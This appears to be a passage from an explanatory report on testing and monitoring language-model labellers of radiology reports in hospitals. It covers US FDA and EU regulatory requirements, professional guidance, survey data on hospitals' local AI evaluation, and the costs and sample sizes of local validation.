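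A hospital needs new test reports when its report template changes, because the old ones no longer represent what radiologists write. It also needs them if staff have repeatedly revised the prompt to correct errors on the old test set, because the score on that set will be too high.

Counting how many reports the labeller flags each month takes almost no effort, but it is a poor way to detect missed cases. In 5,000 reports a month, the labeller above would flag about 242, of which 95 would be true positives, and the monthly count could plausibly range from 197 to 287 by chance. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 60%, the expected count would drop only to 207, which is still within that range.

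Monthly counts are still worth keeping because they can reveal a sudden failure, such as the labeller flagging half of all reports after a template changes. To detect missed cases, someone has to keep reading a sample of the reports the labeller did not flag, especially those that mention the finding.

### What does US regulation require?

In the United States, a labeller's intended use largely determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's final guidance from January, explains which software for supporting clinical decisions falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. In a presentation about the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) list four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

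- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitoring device.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations or options, not one specific diagnosis or instruction.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

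A report labeller reads only text, so it should meet the first criterion, and probably the second. Whether it meets the other two depends on how the hospital uses the labels. Selecting reports for a research dataset involves no decision about a patient's care, so a labeller built only for that purpose is probably not a medical device.

One of the FDA's examples is close to report labelling. The software reads a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. A professional then reviews, revises and finalises the summary. The software fails the third criterion because its output is specific. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the software also analysed the image, FDA oversight would apply.

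The hospital can't assume that the FDA has checked the labeller's accuracy. Software of this kind meets the definition of a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules, so in practice it "may remain outside FDA regulation", as the American College of Radiology says. Lotter, an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, expects little change for AI that reads images, since it remains regulated.

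The FDA still regulates software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alert staff. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when people have little time to think. It is less clear how the rules apply to a labeller that alerts staff to a pneumothorax a radiologist has already diagnosed. A hospital planning such a system should ask the FDA or a regulatory specialist.

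The FDA recommends that developers of software that meets the four criteria describe in plain language the data they relied on and the results of clinical validation. A hospital can ask a vendor for this information. If the hospital wrote its own prompt for a general-purpose model, no vendor will have tested that prompt with that model, so the hospital has to produce the evidence itself.

### What does EU regulation require?

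Two sets of European rules may apply, and both are changing. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, and most of it needs an assessment by an outside body. A labeller used only for research or administration generally doesn't count as one. Hospitals may make and use their own devices without the usual certification only if they meet certain conditions, including documenting the device and reviewing experience with it.

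The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members voted in June to postpone them, and the change took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The current dates are:

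| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses that the Act lists | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component", one of the routes by which an AI system can become high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. This change would probably help software used to sort reports for billing more than software used to decide which patients get a follow-up scan. The European Commission can also limit the AI Act's duties where sector-specific law already contains equivalent ones.

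The device rules may change before the AI Act's duties begin. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing the classification of certain devices and ending fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, 2026, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's 25 November report, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The existing device rules apply until a reform becomes law.

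Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, once they take effect, will fall on the company that supplies the system. Hospitals that use the system will have to arrange human oversight and monitor how it works, but the Act does not specifically require them to test its accuracy on their own reports. A hospital that builds its own labeller may count as the supplier and take on more duties.

### Guidance from professional bodies

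Professional guidance recommends more local checking than the law requires, but it is mostly voluntary and leaves the details to hospitals. In 2024, the American College of Radiology and four other radiology societies, from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint statement on buying and using AI. It advises departments to evaluate a tool in their own setting and to monitor it afterwards. The statement is mainly about AI that reads images, so a department has to adapt the advice to text.

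The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance has seven elements, which include monitoring quality continuously and assessing risk and bias. It is voluntary and covers all kinds of health AI, so it does not specify how many reports a hospital should read or what sensitivity a labeller should have.

TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline published in January 2025, lists what researchers should report about a study of a language model, including the model version, the prompts and how people produced the reference labels. A study can follow the guideline fully even if the labeller it describes is bad. A hospital will find the list most useful for judging whether a published result applies to its own plans, and for recording its own test so that someone can repeat it.

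### How many hospitals test AI on their own data?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test at least some of it. National surveys have not asked about report labellers, so the closest figures concern models that predict outcomes such as readmission. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give the share of hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated it:

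| Type of evaluation | 2023: any models | 2023: most or all models | 2024: any models | 2024: most or all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after deployment | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% |

The better-known figures come from a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues, which used the 2023 survey. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals using such models had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated bias. Both are close to the 2023 figures for "most or all models", so comparing the 61% with the 82% for 2024 would probably exaggerate the improvement. The rise from 63% to 71% is a fairer comparison.

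*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 46.7% of hospitals using predictive models did all three kinds of evaluation for most or all of their models in 2024. Another 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models, although some may have tested a few.

The surveys probably overstate how thoroughly hospitals test their models. About half of the hospitals responded, typically through a senior IT manager reporting on the hospital's own practice. A hospital could answer "yes" whether it had checked 50 cases or 5,000. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy.

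Generative AI has since spread quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from about 32% in 2024. Part of that increase comes from a change in the question, because the 2024 survey counted only generative AI built into the electronic health record. On that basis, the 2025 share was 61%, still almost double the 2024 figure.

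The most common use was drafting notes from recorded conversations, at 73% of hospitals. The surveyed use most similar to report labelling is probably suggesting billing codes from the patient's chart, at 45%. The study has no figures on local testing, so it doesn't show whether testing has kept up with adoption.

### Is local validation worth the cost?

Critics of local validation can point out that, besides labelling reports, a hospital has to extract them securely, agree on definitions and find someone who can analyse the results. Agarwal and colleagues' brain MRI labels took six months to produce. Requiring every hospital to repeat such work would be wasteful if most of them use the same model for the same labels.

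A strict testing requirement would burden small hospitals most and could widen the technology gap, since they already use less AI. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. Better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were also more likely to test them, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that the technology gap can become a gap in care for rural and independent hospitals serving vulnerable patients.

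Shared testing is one alternative. In 2024, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of laboratories that would test health AI for many hospitals. Such a laboratory could pay for thousands of labelled reports and measure performance on rare findings far better than a small hospital could. It could also find general weaknesses, such as trouble with negation, before hospitals bought the product.

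But a shared test can't cover every local convention, because hospitals use abbreviations such as "R/O" in different ways. With a laboratory's result, a hospital could focus its own test on its abbreviations, templates and definitions. That test should be smaller, but the hospital would still need it.

A single test soon becomes outdated, which is a reason to test more often. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in 2023 that recurring local validation should replace the usual practice of validating a model once at another institution. A hospital also needs to measure its labeller's sensitivity at the start. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a later figure of 80% is a decline or whether sensitivity was always that low.

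Reading the reports also often takes less time than critics suggest. For the enriched sample above, two readers would need about nine hours in total at 20 seconds a report, plus time to settle disagreements. Agarwal and colleagues spent part of their six months deciding what the labels meant, and a hospital that skips this step will have labels whose meaning nobody has agreed on.

A much smaller test can catch the worst failures. A hospital could collect 30 positive reports and 30 negative reports that mention the finding, and require the labeller to get at least 25 of each right. A labeller that guessed at random would get 25 or more of the positives right only about once in 6,000 attempts, while one with 95% sensitivity would fall short of 25 about once in 300. The negatives catch a labeller that marks everything as positive. The test would expose an encoder with an untrained classification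 head in an afternoon, but it can't distinguish 85% sensitivity from 95%.

For very rare findings, a hospital may not have enough reports of its own to test the labeller adequately. If it writes 20,000 reports a year, a finding present in 0.1% of them will give it about 20 positives. Even if the labeller identifies 19 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 76% to 99%. The hospital can pool reports with others that use the same definitions and similar templates. Otherwise, it can still use the labeller to flag likely cases for earlier review, provided that staff do not treat an unflagged report as negative.
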